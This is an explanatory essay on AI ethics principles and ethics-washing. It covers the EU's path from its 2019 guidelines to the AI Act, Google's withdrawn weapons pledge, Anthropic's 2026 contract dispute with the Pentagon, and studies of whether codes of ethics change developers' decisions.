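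Mittelstadt's comparison explains well why vague principles stay weak after publication, but it is less helpful in explaining why their drafters made them vague.

### Why drafters leave criteria out

Insincerity is only one of several likely reasons that organisations commit to guidelines without any governance mechanism. This weakens the case for assuming, as AlgorithmWatch suggested in 2019, that such commitments are "mere window-dressing" until the organisation proves otherwise.

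One reason is that the drafters don't agree on what the principles mean. Everyone can support fairness because they mean different things by it. Among the documents that Corrêa and colleagues compared, the Internet Society linked fairness to AI that creates opportunities for all, while a New Zealand group defined it as AI that doesn't unjustly harm people. An AI health service that works well but is available only in cities may meet the New Zealand group's definition but not the Internet Society's.

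Jobin and colleagues found the same pattern in other principles. Companies tended to say AI should benefit customers, while other drafters named "humanity", the planet or "all sentient creatures". For transparency, companies mostly proposed technical solutions, while data protection offices and non-profits wanted audits. A committee that had to choose among these might never finish drafting. Mittelstadt therefore warns against treating agreement on a word as agreement on what to do.

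Bargaining makes the problem worse, because deleting a sentence is usually the easiest way to settle an argument about it. The EU's expert group had 52 members. Suppose that any member could block a sentence, and that each had a 3% chance of objecting to a particular specific one. The chance that nobody objects is

0.97⁵² ≈ 0.21

So a sentence that nearly everybody likes would survive only about one time in five. A vague sentence with a 0.1% chance of offending each member would survive about 95% of the time. Real committees trade favours and overrule people, so these numbers only illustrate how a large committee can produce an empty text even if every member wanted a strong one.

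Companies may also prefer vague ethical principles because they help put off regulation. Ben Wagner argued this in a 2018 essay that described ethics as an "escape from regulation". Hagendorff explains that when companies write their own guidelines and join ethics associations, legislators may conclude that the industry can govern itself and that no new law is necessary. The companies give up very little in return, since their promises carry no clear obligations.

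A wish to delay regulation plausibly explains why some companies publish principles without criteria, but it can't explain the whole pattern. If it were the main cause, we would expect governments to write much firmer documents than companies do. But more than four fifths of the government documents in Corrêa and colleagues' sample proposed nothing binding. Some governments may also have wanted to delay regulation, to attract investment, but many probably just hadn't decided what to require.

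A less sinister reason is weak demand from customers. Carroll and colleagues asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems that differed on eleven ethical principles. On average, participants cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency. But the largest group, 47% of participants, showed no preference for any principle except responsibility, which Carroll and colleagues interpret as leaving ethics to regulators. A company can't expect customers like these to reward it for spending a year defining fairness.

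### When it makes sense to be vague

Some vagueness is useful. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the 1990s that societies depend on "incompletely theorised agreements", where people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, a religious believer and an atheist can both support a ban on torture. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. They argued that people worried about present harms, such as biased software, should work with people worried about much more powerful future systems on policies both groups support, and leave their deeper disagreement for later.

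This is good advice, but it supports most AI principles less than it might seem to. In Sunstein's example, people agree on a specific ban on torture and disagree about the theory behind it. People who sign "AI should be fair" usually agree on the abstraction and disagree about cases. Sunstein recognised that this second kind of agreement can be valuable, as when a divided country adopts a constitution with broadly worded rights. But a constitution usually comes with courts that decide what the rights mean.

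The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave a different defence in 1992. Kaplow compared rules, which lawmakers make precise in advance, with standards, which a judge or regulator makes precise afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard. Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to do the research first. Standards cost more to use, because drivers have to guess what they mean and courts have to argue about each accident. So a rule is cheaper overall when

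number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose a precise test for hiring software would cost a regulator €2 million more to write than a requirement that the software be "fair", and that each dispute would cost €30,000 under the vague requirement and €5,000 under the test. The test saves €25,000 per dispute, so it pays for itself after 80 disputes. The regulator should write the test if it expects thousands of similar disputes, but keep the vague requirement and learn from each case if it expects only five very different ones.

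The argument fits new technology well. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. A very precise text from 2019 would probably have aged even worse. Mittelstadt also concedes that, at best, ambiguity lets people specify a requirement to suit each setting.

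But Kaplow's standards always have someone to apply them. "Drive safely" constrains drivers because a court can decide, after a crash, that 90 kilometres an hour in fog was unsafe. Without a court, the phrase would be easy to write and use, and whoever got hit would bear the consequences. Most of the documents in the mapping studies are in that position, because their drafters put off defining fairness or safety without giving the job to anyone else.

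A vague principle can become specific later if someone has the authority to interpret it and apply it to real cases. Their decisions also have to be public and count as precedent, or each dispute has to be settled from scratch. Medicine developed its detailed norms in roughly this way. A company's ethics board could do the same if it published its rulings and managers had to follow them. If it could only advise in private, it could meet for years without making the company's principles any more specific.

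### From guidelines to law in the European Union

The EU is a good test of these arguments because it started with vague guidelines and later passed a law. The Commission's expert group published a draft of the guidelines in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final version followed on 8 April 2019.

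The philosopher Thomas Metzinger attacked the guidelines that same week in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, although he was a member of the group. He had worked on its "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. The proposed list included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. In slides for a March 2019 meeting at the European Parliament, he reported that no non-negotiable red lines were left and that industry had dominated the guidelines.

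AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* gives a similar account from another member, Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC. Pachl said that the head of DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft, had made sure that the term "red lines" was removed from the document. A section on long-term risks was also removed. The head of DigitalEurope declined to comment.

Metzinger and Pachl both lost the argument, and the other side's account is missing. The mathematician Olle Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), but he is hardly neutral because he had helped Metzinger with text that the group didn't use. Still, Metzinger, a philosopher, and Pachl, a consumer advocate, had different reasons to care, and their accounts match. It is fairly safe to conclude that industry members pushed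 for the deletion, but it is less clear whether they wanted to delay regulation or simply disliked the wording. In an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger describes the guidelines as a compromise he was not proud of, but also as "the best in the world on the subject".

The guidelines did gain some content through an accompanying list of questions for developers, which companies began testing in the summer of 2019, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The expert group published a revised list in July 2020. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, it ties accountability to risk management, processes that outsiders can audit, and a way for people to seek redress. An auditor could look for all of these, but developers filled in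 the list themselves, and no answer could block a product's release.

In February 2020, the Commission published a policy paper as its next step towards a law, which disappointed many members of the expert group. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two of the group's ethicists complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

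The Act has banned social scoring in the EU since February 2025, so one of Metzinger's red lines is now law. The lobbying of 2019, whatever its motive, only kept that ban out of the guidelines. His other red line is not law, because the Act doesn't cover military systems.

The vaguer principles have been harder to turn into criteria. The table shows how one of them, that AI should be accurate and robust, would apply to software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk.

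| Stage | What the developer must do | Who checks | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, 2019 | Make the system accurate and robust | Nobody | Nothing |
| Assessment list, 2020 | Answer questions about accuracy | The developer | Nothing |
| AI Act, 2024 | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it | The developer first, then national authorities | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, once the duty applies |
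| Technical standards, in preparation | Follow agreed methods (optional, but doing so creates a presumption that the system meets the Act) | As under the Act | As under the Act |

The Act added someone to check compliance and a penalty, both of which the guidelines lacked, but it doesn't specify how accurate a system must be. Its requirement of "appropriate" accuracy is a standard in Kaplow's sense. Legislators left the details to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, whose committees include many people from industry. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, and the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. Because the standards have to cover both exam marking and hiring software, even the finished versions may specify how to measure errors but let developers decide how many are acceptable.

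The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards weren't ready, and legislators agreed. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The ban on social scoring, which needed no technical standard, stayed in force.

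Metzinger had accused industry of using ethics debates to buy time. Hiring software will have gone more than eight and a half years between the guidelines of April 2019 and enforceable duties. The guidelines can account for at most about two years of that delay, between their publication and the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, and the Commission spent some of that time working out what to regulate. EU law is slow even without ethics guidelines. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took six years and four months from the Commission's proposal in January 2012 until it applied in May 2018. The high-risk duties in the AI Act will take six years and seven months from proposal to application.

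The defenders of vagueness can claim a partial success too. The guidelines led to a law that reused many of their ideas. But the principles gained force only after legislators gave national authorities the power to fine companies, and the hardest part, deciding how good a system has to be, is still unfinished. If the standards are late again, legislators could postpone the duties a second time, or let them start anyway and leave regulators and courts to decide what "appropriate" means for each hiring system.

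## How can an outsider tell ethics-washing from an honest but vague promise?

Until regulators or courts decide what a word like "appropriate" requires, outsiders have to judge a company's promises for themselves. An honest company and a cynical one can publish the same vague sentence, so the wording rarely shows which is which. Outsiders can learn more from what a company does when its principles conflict with something it wants.

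### Motive and conduct

People who write about ethics-washing disagree about what it means. Some say a company is ethics-washing if it talks about ethics in order to improve its image or put off regulation. Others say a company is ethics-washing if it advertises a commitment to ethics and doesn't act on it, whatever its motive.

Defining ethics-washing by motive is closer to the everyday idea of hypocrisy, but outsiders can rarely prove a motive. When a company publishes a fairness principle, the engineer who drafted it may believe in it, the head of communications may want good headlines, and the lawyers may hope it will keep a regulator away. It isn't clear whose motive counts as the company's, and the emails that might reveal these motives are usually private.

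Conduct is easier to observe, but someone still has to decide how big a gap between promise and behaviour is too big. A company that skips one safety review in a hundred has broken its promise, but few people would call its whole policy a sham. Outsiders also can't rely on whether a company changed its practice after publishing a principle, because a company that already treated people fairly had nothing to change.

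Outsiders should start with conduct, since they can at least gather evidence about it. If a bank promises a human appeal to everyone its software turns down but offers none, critics can fairly say that it broke its promise. To say that the bank never meant to offer appeals, they need evidence of what it intended at the time, such as a memo from the week of the announcement. If the promise is too vague to break and changes no decisions, they can call it window dressing without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

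### How policy and practice come apart

Sociologists were studying this problem long before AI companies published ethical principles. In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal policies because other people expect them to, rather than because the policies help with the work. A school or hospital without the usual committees would look illegitimate, but following every policy strictly would slow everyone down. Managers therefore keep the policy on paper and let staff carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

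In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation doesn't do what its policy requires. For example, an AI company requires a bias review before every release, but a product team releases a hiring tool without one. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation follows its policy, but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. For example, the company reviews the hiring tool as required, but the review form has no question about age, and the tool still rejects good applicants over 50.

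Bromley and Powell thought means-ends decoupling was becoming more common, because governments, funders and ratings agencies increasingly check whether organisations follow their own policies. An auditor who asks only for the paperwork will catch the team that skipped its bias review but pass the company with the useless form. To catch that company, the auditor would need to know who applied for jobs and who got them.

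Neither kind of decoupling proves bad faith. The people who fill in the useless form may believe it protects applicants, and the team that skipped its review may have forgotten about it.

### Does the ethics office have any power?

Many AI companies have set up boards or offices to put their principles into practice. An outsider can often find out whether anyone else in the company has to listen to them, even without knowing their members' intentions. A 2025 paper in the Canadian Journal of Philosophy turned this into a test, using a theory of power that the organisation theorist David Hickson and colleagues published in 1971. In that theory, a department has power if other departments depend on it, so that closing it would seriously disrupt the organisation. By this test, an ethics office without such power is merely symbolic.

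Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council is the paper's main example. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019 to help it apply its AI Principles to difficult subjects such as facial recognition. The members were unpaid outsiders who would meet four times a year, and Google's teams were free to ignore their recommendations. Thousands of employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

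An office needs to meet all three of the theory's conditions, at least to some degree.

| Condition | What it means for an ethics office | Google's council |
|---|---|---|
| It copes with uncertainty | It influences decisions whose effects on users, regulators or the public are hard to predict | It could discuss such decisions but had no say in them |
| It is hard to replace | It has expertise that the company can't easily get elsewhere | Its members were experts, but Google could have consulted others |
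| It is central | Its work connects with that of other teams, and their main work would soon suffer without it | It would have met four times a year, outside the company's normal work |

The council clearly fails on centrality, which is enough to make it symbolic. Google's design for it is better evidence of this than its closure after nine days, because no committee could become indispensable that quickly.

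Google could ignore the council's advice, but it could not easily ignore the thousands of engineers who opposed the council and were expensive to replace. Pressure from employees like these can give an ethics office real power, because managers then need the office to prevent conflict. Pressure from customers and governments can have the same effect.

The test applies to one office at a time, so a symbolic council doesn't make all of a company's ethics work symbolic. Reviewers in Google's cloud division, for example, had some power to turn away paying customers. Reuters reported in 2021 that the division had rejected a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, after weeks of internal discussion about the ethics.

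An ethics office can also have power and still be part of ethics-washing. It may be too small for the company it oversees, or enforce the principles only when no deadline is near. In the worst case, executives could use a respected one to cover up misconduct. An outsider needs to ask about the office's budget, whether projects require its approval, how often it has refused, and whether staff may criticise the company in public.

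Under the test, a company that advertises its ethics office should answer such questions, and if it refuses, that is a reason to suspect ethics-washing. The reason is fairly weak, because a sincere company may stay silent on the advice of cautious lawyers, and an insincere one can hire someone to write thoughtful replies. A list of projects the office stopped would be much harder to fake.

### What happened to Google's pledge on weapons?

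The principles that the council was supposed to apply began with a protest at Google, which had been developing AI to analyse drone footage for the US military under Project Maven. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and that dozens resigned the next month. Google then said that it would not renew the contract, and it published its AI Principles only days later, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. The principles came after the decision to leave Maven, so they didn't cause it, and the protest probably caused both.

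Besides general aims, Google's AI principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* (Coldewey, 2018) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions.

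Google's promises on weapons and surveillance were more concrete than most AI principles of the time. If Google had started selling missile guidance, it would clearly have broken its word. Project Maven was a harder case, because Google could have said that the software's main purpose was to analyse images, even if the military later used those images to choose targets. The promise on surveillance depended on international norms that governments dispute. SpaceWar's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) notes that Google also left itself plenty of room for other military work, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

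The best evidence that the pledge constrained Google came in October 2018, when the company dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract, so it might have dropped out anyway. In December 2022 it won a share of the successor contract, worth up to $9 billion, without having changed its pledge. The pledge seems to have stopped Google from building weapons, but it let managers decide how much computing to sell to the military.

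Enforcement depended heavily on Google's employees, who made the company give up a contract in 2018. When some of them later argued that a cloud contract with the Israeli government violated the principles, Google kept the contract, and in 2024 it fired dozens of employees after sit-ins at its offices.

In February 2025 Google removed the list of banned applications. Jikguard's *Google releases responsible AI report while removing its anti-weapons pledge* (2025) points out that the company's annual report on responsible AI, released at the same time, didn't mention weapons or surveillance. In a blog post, *Responsible AI*, Google justified the change by arguing that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that countries were competing to lead in it. It said democracies should win that competition, and companies that share their values should work with governments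 on AI that protects people and supports national security. In place of the list, Google promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to judge whether the benefits of each project substantially outweigh its risks.

Dropping a ban on all weapons is reasonable, because the ban would cover even a system that shoots down drones over a city, and many people who opposed Maven might want a democracy to have one. Google's reasons do less to explain why it dropped its limit on surveillance, which had ruled out only surveillance that violated accepted norms.

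The removal is some evidence that the pledge had mattered. Google would have had little reason to drop a promise that blocked nothing, so it probably wanted to do work that the list ruled out, or expected to want to. It may also have wanted to avoid charges of hypocrisy over work it was already doing. The removal doesn't show that Google was insincere in 2018, since a company can honestly change its mind in nearly seven years. But the pledge gave little protection to anyone who relied on it, because Google could withdraw it with a blog post and faced no penalty.

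It also left outsiders with less to check. They could compare a product with a list of banned uses, but they can't easily dispute Google's own weighing of costs and benefits. Google still describes the AI Principles as its "north star standards" in its latest progress report, according to PC Gamer.

### When a promise is expensive to keep

Almost any company can publish a principle, so publishing one is weak evidence of sincerity. Keeping it at a large loss, such as by giving up a major contract, is stronger evidence because far fewer insincere companies would do so.

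Some invented numbers show the size of the difference. Suppose an outsider thinks at first that a company is as likely to be sincere as not. A sincere company would publish principles 95% of the time, and an insincere one 90% of the time. Once the company publishes, the chance that it is sincere is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The outsider has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that the company turns down a big contract that conflicts with its principles, and that a sincere company would do so 60% of the time and an insincere one only 5% of the time. The chance becomes

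(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.92

This calculation assumes that refusing is a real sacrifice for the company. If good publicity would lead an insincere company to refuse 30% of the time, the chance that the company is sincere falls to 67%.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, faced such a choice in February 2026. It had signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had also built safeguards against these uses into the model. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave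 Anthropic three days to accept the new term, and the company refused on 26 February.

Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's case that day in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", although such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. Amodei also argued that surveillance law hasn't caught up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

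The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reports. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say. "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, Parnell said in a statement quoted by the news site Common Dreams. Unlike Anthropic's executives, elected officials answer to voters for military decisions. The department also worried about reliability. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that a senior official feared the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic said the episode was a misunderstanding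 and that it had no remote "kill switch".

The two sides therefore disagreed mainly over who should decide whether to allow a use that is lawful but that the supplier considers wrong or unsafe. The Pentagon said Congress and the military should decide. Anthropic thought a supplier could set limits in the contract, and a customer who disliked them could go elsewhere.

In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and the company sued in two courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found "unlawful retaliation". Lin also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting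 of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026). On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it.

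The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic meant these two limits. Amodei's statement listed the threats against the company, including the supply chain designation, so Anthropic knew roughly what it was risking. Anthropic says the designation has since cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Common Dreams also reports that employees and outside experts praised Amodei, and a reputation for principle can attract staff and customers. But few companies would plan to lose that much business for publicity.

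The evidence does not extend to Anthropic's other promises. In the same month, the company loosened its frontier safety framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The episode also does not show that Anthropic is simply more principled than Google, because Google's original pledge was broader. Google had promised to stay out of weapons altogether, whereas Anthropic accepted the military's use of Claude in planning operations and objected to only two uses.

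The courts also had trouble determining the government's motive. Lin concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The appeals court found that the department had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI. If judges with access to official records can disagree about why people acted, an outsider who has only a company's website is unlikely to work out why the company made a promise.

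The appeals court avoided this problem with Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, it accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling has made such promises riskier to keep, and a supplier that drops its own limits next year may be acting out of fear rather than insincerity.

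### What a company's vocabulary can show

Companies make most of their decisions out of public view, but anyone can analyse what they publish. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines the publications of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It covers 424 articles that the company put on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, along with its research publications. The researchers used software to count how often 75 concepts appeared each year, treating variants such as "safe" and "safely" as one, and to sort related phrases into themes. They then read the documents that used the word "ethics" or a variant of it.

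Only 16 of the 424 articles on OpenAI's website (3.8%) used the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it just once. The website mentioned ethics 7 times, risk 386 times and safety 687 times in 2024, the peak year for all three words. The article that mentioned ethics most announced a new compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word "ethics" in the main text. The word was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of 180, and two of the three that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

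Wilfley and colleagues' counts don't support their conclusion that they found "significant ethics washing". A company has to signal a commitment to ethics before it can be ethics-washing, and one that hardly uses the word is signalling very little. OpenAI does talk constantly about safety, and that talk might be empty, but to find out, a researcher would have to compare it with what the company tested, delayed or cancelled. Wilfley and colleagues also recommend that future research compare statements with technical practice.

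Word counts can also mislead. An article on how to stop a chatbot from insulting minorities may be about ethics without ever using the word. Counts can also include words used in an unrelated sense. The website's mentions of "policy" jumped to 143 in 2017, but the jump had nothing to do with governance. In machine learning, a "policy" is the rule by which a program chooses its actions. Wilfley and colleagues spotted this by looking at the surrounding phrases.

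The study gives good evidence for the narrower claim that OpenAI presents its concerns to the public mainly as matters of safety and risk, and uses ethical language more when it writes for academics. Wilfley and colleagues think this framing favours technical staff over social scientists and the people AI affects. That is plausible, but hiring and budget records would be better evidence than vocabulary.

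The simplest text analysis may be the most useful to an outsider. Anybody who compares Google's principles before and after February 2025 can prove that the company withdrew a promise. A close reading can also show whether a promise contains any criterion, though neither method shows what the company did next.

### Can the accusation go too far?

In 2020, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti used the term "ethics bashing" for the view that ethics itself is the problem, and that if companies use it to avoid regulation, perhaps everyone should drop it and pass laws instead. Bietti argued that critics who hold this view make the same mistake as the companies, since both treat ethics as whatever corporate ethics boards and guidelines produce. Moral philosophy is a way of working out what we should do, and it remains valuable even if a company misuses its vocabulary.

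Gijs van Maanen agreed in 2022 that abuse is no reason to abandon ethics, but thought ethicists deserved some of the blame. Van Maanen argued that powerful companies can easily take over an ethics of abstract principles and dilemmas, and wanted ethicists to start from questions about particular cases and the politics behind them, and to learn from comparable cases. The history of Google's pledge fits this view, since employees who asked who would use the drone software achieved more than a council set up to discuss principles.

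Defenders of the ethics-washing accusation can reply that it relies on ethics rather than attacking it, because complaining that a company fell short of an ethical standard makes sense only if the standard matters. Ethics and law also aren't alternatives, because legislators need ethical arguments to decide what to prohibit. The EU's ban on social scoring, for instance, was one of the red lines that ethicists proposed before it became law.

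This reply works for accusations that a company could in principle disprove. If a critic says that a company's ethics office has never stopped a project, the company can answer by naming a project it stopped. But a critic who treats every statement about ethics as a cover for profit leaves the company no possible answer, and no longer distinguishes companies that lie from those that don't.

Careless accusations can also make companies less open. A company that publishes no principles can't be guilty of ethics-washing, so if publishing them brings only ridicule, saying nothing is safest. The public would then lose even the weak promises it has now. Critics can reduce this risk by giving companies credit for specifics, such as a narrow promise that the company might fail to keep, or an admission that it broke one.

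## Do written principles change what developers decide?

Researchers rarely get to watch a manager decide whether to release a product, so they have used less direct methods. They have given software developers ethical problems to solve with and without a code of ethics, compared companies that have codes with companies that don't, and interviewed people whose job is to apply ethical principles. Reading a code seems to have little effect by itself. A code that senior managers support may have much more, although most of the evidence for that comes from people's reports about their own workplaces.

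### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and presents it as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it serves that purpose, using 63 software engineering students, who earned extra credit, and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

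Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it, and could open the full text in another tab.

Everyone then chose one of two actions, or "unsure", for each of the same 11 dilemmas, shown in random order. Seven dilemmas came from questions programmers had posted on a forum, and four from an older study of business students. Two resembled real scandals. In one, the developer could write software that cheats a test, as Volkswagen's did when it detected an emissions inspection. In the other, the developer could copy company data to a personal drive to work at home, much as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo had done before leaving for a competitor.

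McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. They used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether one group's answers tend to rank higher than the other's, and corrected for running many tests, since each extra test makes a chance difference more likely. Removing two students who had barely looked at the code didn't change the result.

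The table gives the answers to three of the dilemmas.

| Choice | Professionals with the code | Professionals without it | Students with the code | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write test-cheating software | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Copy company data to a personal drive | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| Take the first option in another dilemma about intellectual property | 35 of 49 (71%) | 28 of 56 (50%) | 13 of 29 (45%) | 16 of 34 (47%) |

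Four in ten professionals were willing to write the cheating software, and the share was slightly higher among those who had seen the code of ethics. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

The 21-point gap in the last row could be due to chance. It would pass the usual 5% test on its own, but the experiment made 22 comparisons (11 for each type of participant), and chance alone would produce at least one gap that large about 40% of the time. The students' answers to the same dilemma were almost identical in the two groups.

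### How much does a null result prove?

McNamara and colleagues found no evidence that the code changes decisions. That is different from finding that it doesn't change them, because small groups can hide a real effect. Among professionals, the share willing to cheat was 5.4 percentage points higher with the code, and the standard error of that difference is about 9.6 points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore

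5.4 ± 1.96 × 9.6 ≈ −13 to +24 percentage points

The data are compatible with a code that cuts the share of would-be cheats from 38% to about 24%, a worthwhile reduction for any company, or one that raises it above 60%. They make a dramatic improvement unlikely. With groups this size, the experiment would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement only if the code cut the share to about 15%, even before correcting for multiple tests.

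The comparison was also demanding because participants in the control group had just read that their company had strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore compared a detailed code with a one-line reminder rather than with nothing. Participants read the code only once, in a questionnaire. They received no training in it and never saw a colleague lose a job for breaking it.

Participants reported what they would do rather than what they had done. McNamara and colleagues chose this method partly because people in their pilot interviews were uncomfortable discussing their own real dilemmas. The answers could be wrong in either direction. With a real boss and deadline, more developers might write the software regardless of the code. But a code in a real workplace can help in ways a questionnaire can't capture, for example by giving two nervous colleagues the same reason to refuse. Participants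 don't seem to have tried hard to look good, since so many admitted they would cheat.

A more encouraging side-finding concerns the 19 students who mentioned, after the questionnaire, that they had recognised the Volkswagen story. None of them had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students (p = 0.013). The researchers didn't assign this knowledge at random, so the difference may arise because students who follow the news are more careful people. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, which was too few to test. Still, it is plausible that developers learn more from a real case like Volkswagen's, which cost the company $30 billion, than from a list of duties.

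Experiments like this one are rare in AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published up to August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106, and only two included a controlled experiment. Researchers therefore know a good deal about what AI developers think of principles but very little about how principles affect what developers do. Larger-scale evidence has to come from codes of conduct in ordinary businesses.

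### Decades of research on company codes

Critics were calling corporate codes "window-dressing" by 1980, long before anyone applied the phrase to AI. In *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, Kaptein and Schwartz collected 79 studies of whether the codes work. Of these, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak positive relationship, 33% found no significant relationship, and 14% had mixed results. Only one study found that a code could be counterproductive.

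That count can't settle the question because it gives a survey of two hotels the same weight as a study of hundreds of companies. A bigger problem is that 61% of the studies asked people for their perceptions, such as whether colleagues behaved ethically or whether the company's code had helped. In a 1980 survey by one research centre, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with their own company's code. Kaptein and Schwartz point out that such answers tell us what people think of a code and are open to bias. Managers who introduced a code, for example, are unlikely to call it useless.

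Only four of the 79 studies used more or less objective data, and their results conflict. One compared 485 American manufacturers by how often federal agencies had taken civil action against them in the 1970s. The difference between companies with and without a code was slight and not statistically significant. But companies in legal trouble have more reason to adopt a code, which could hide a real benefit.

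The other result favours codes. Six months after Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport introduced one, damage to company vehicles had fallen by 25%. That figure comes from the airport's own records, not anyone's opinion. But the study compared a single employer before and after, and something else that changed in those six months may explain the drop. Kaptein co-wrote the study and has helped more than 40 companies develop codes, so the result should be replicated independently.

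Older experiments suggest that who backs a text matters more than its wording. In a 1979 experiment, 165 business students played a game in which they could pay kickbacks. Those who received a letter from the company president supporting ethical behaviour behaved more ethically than those whose letter from the president didn't mention ethics. In a 1982 study, participants imagined that their boss wanted them to sign a report containing a false profit figure. Some were told that the company's code granted amnesty to anyone who went over the boss's head, and others that the code didn't cover the situation. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. The researchers concluded that codes don't really work, but Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the experiment showed only that the boss had more influence than the code.

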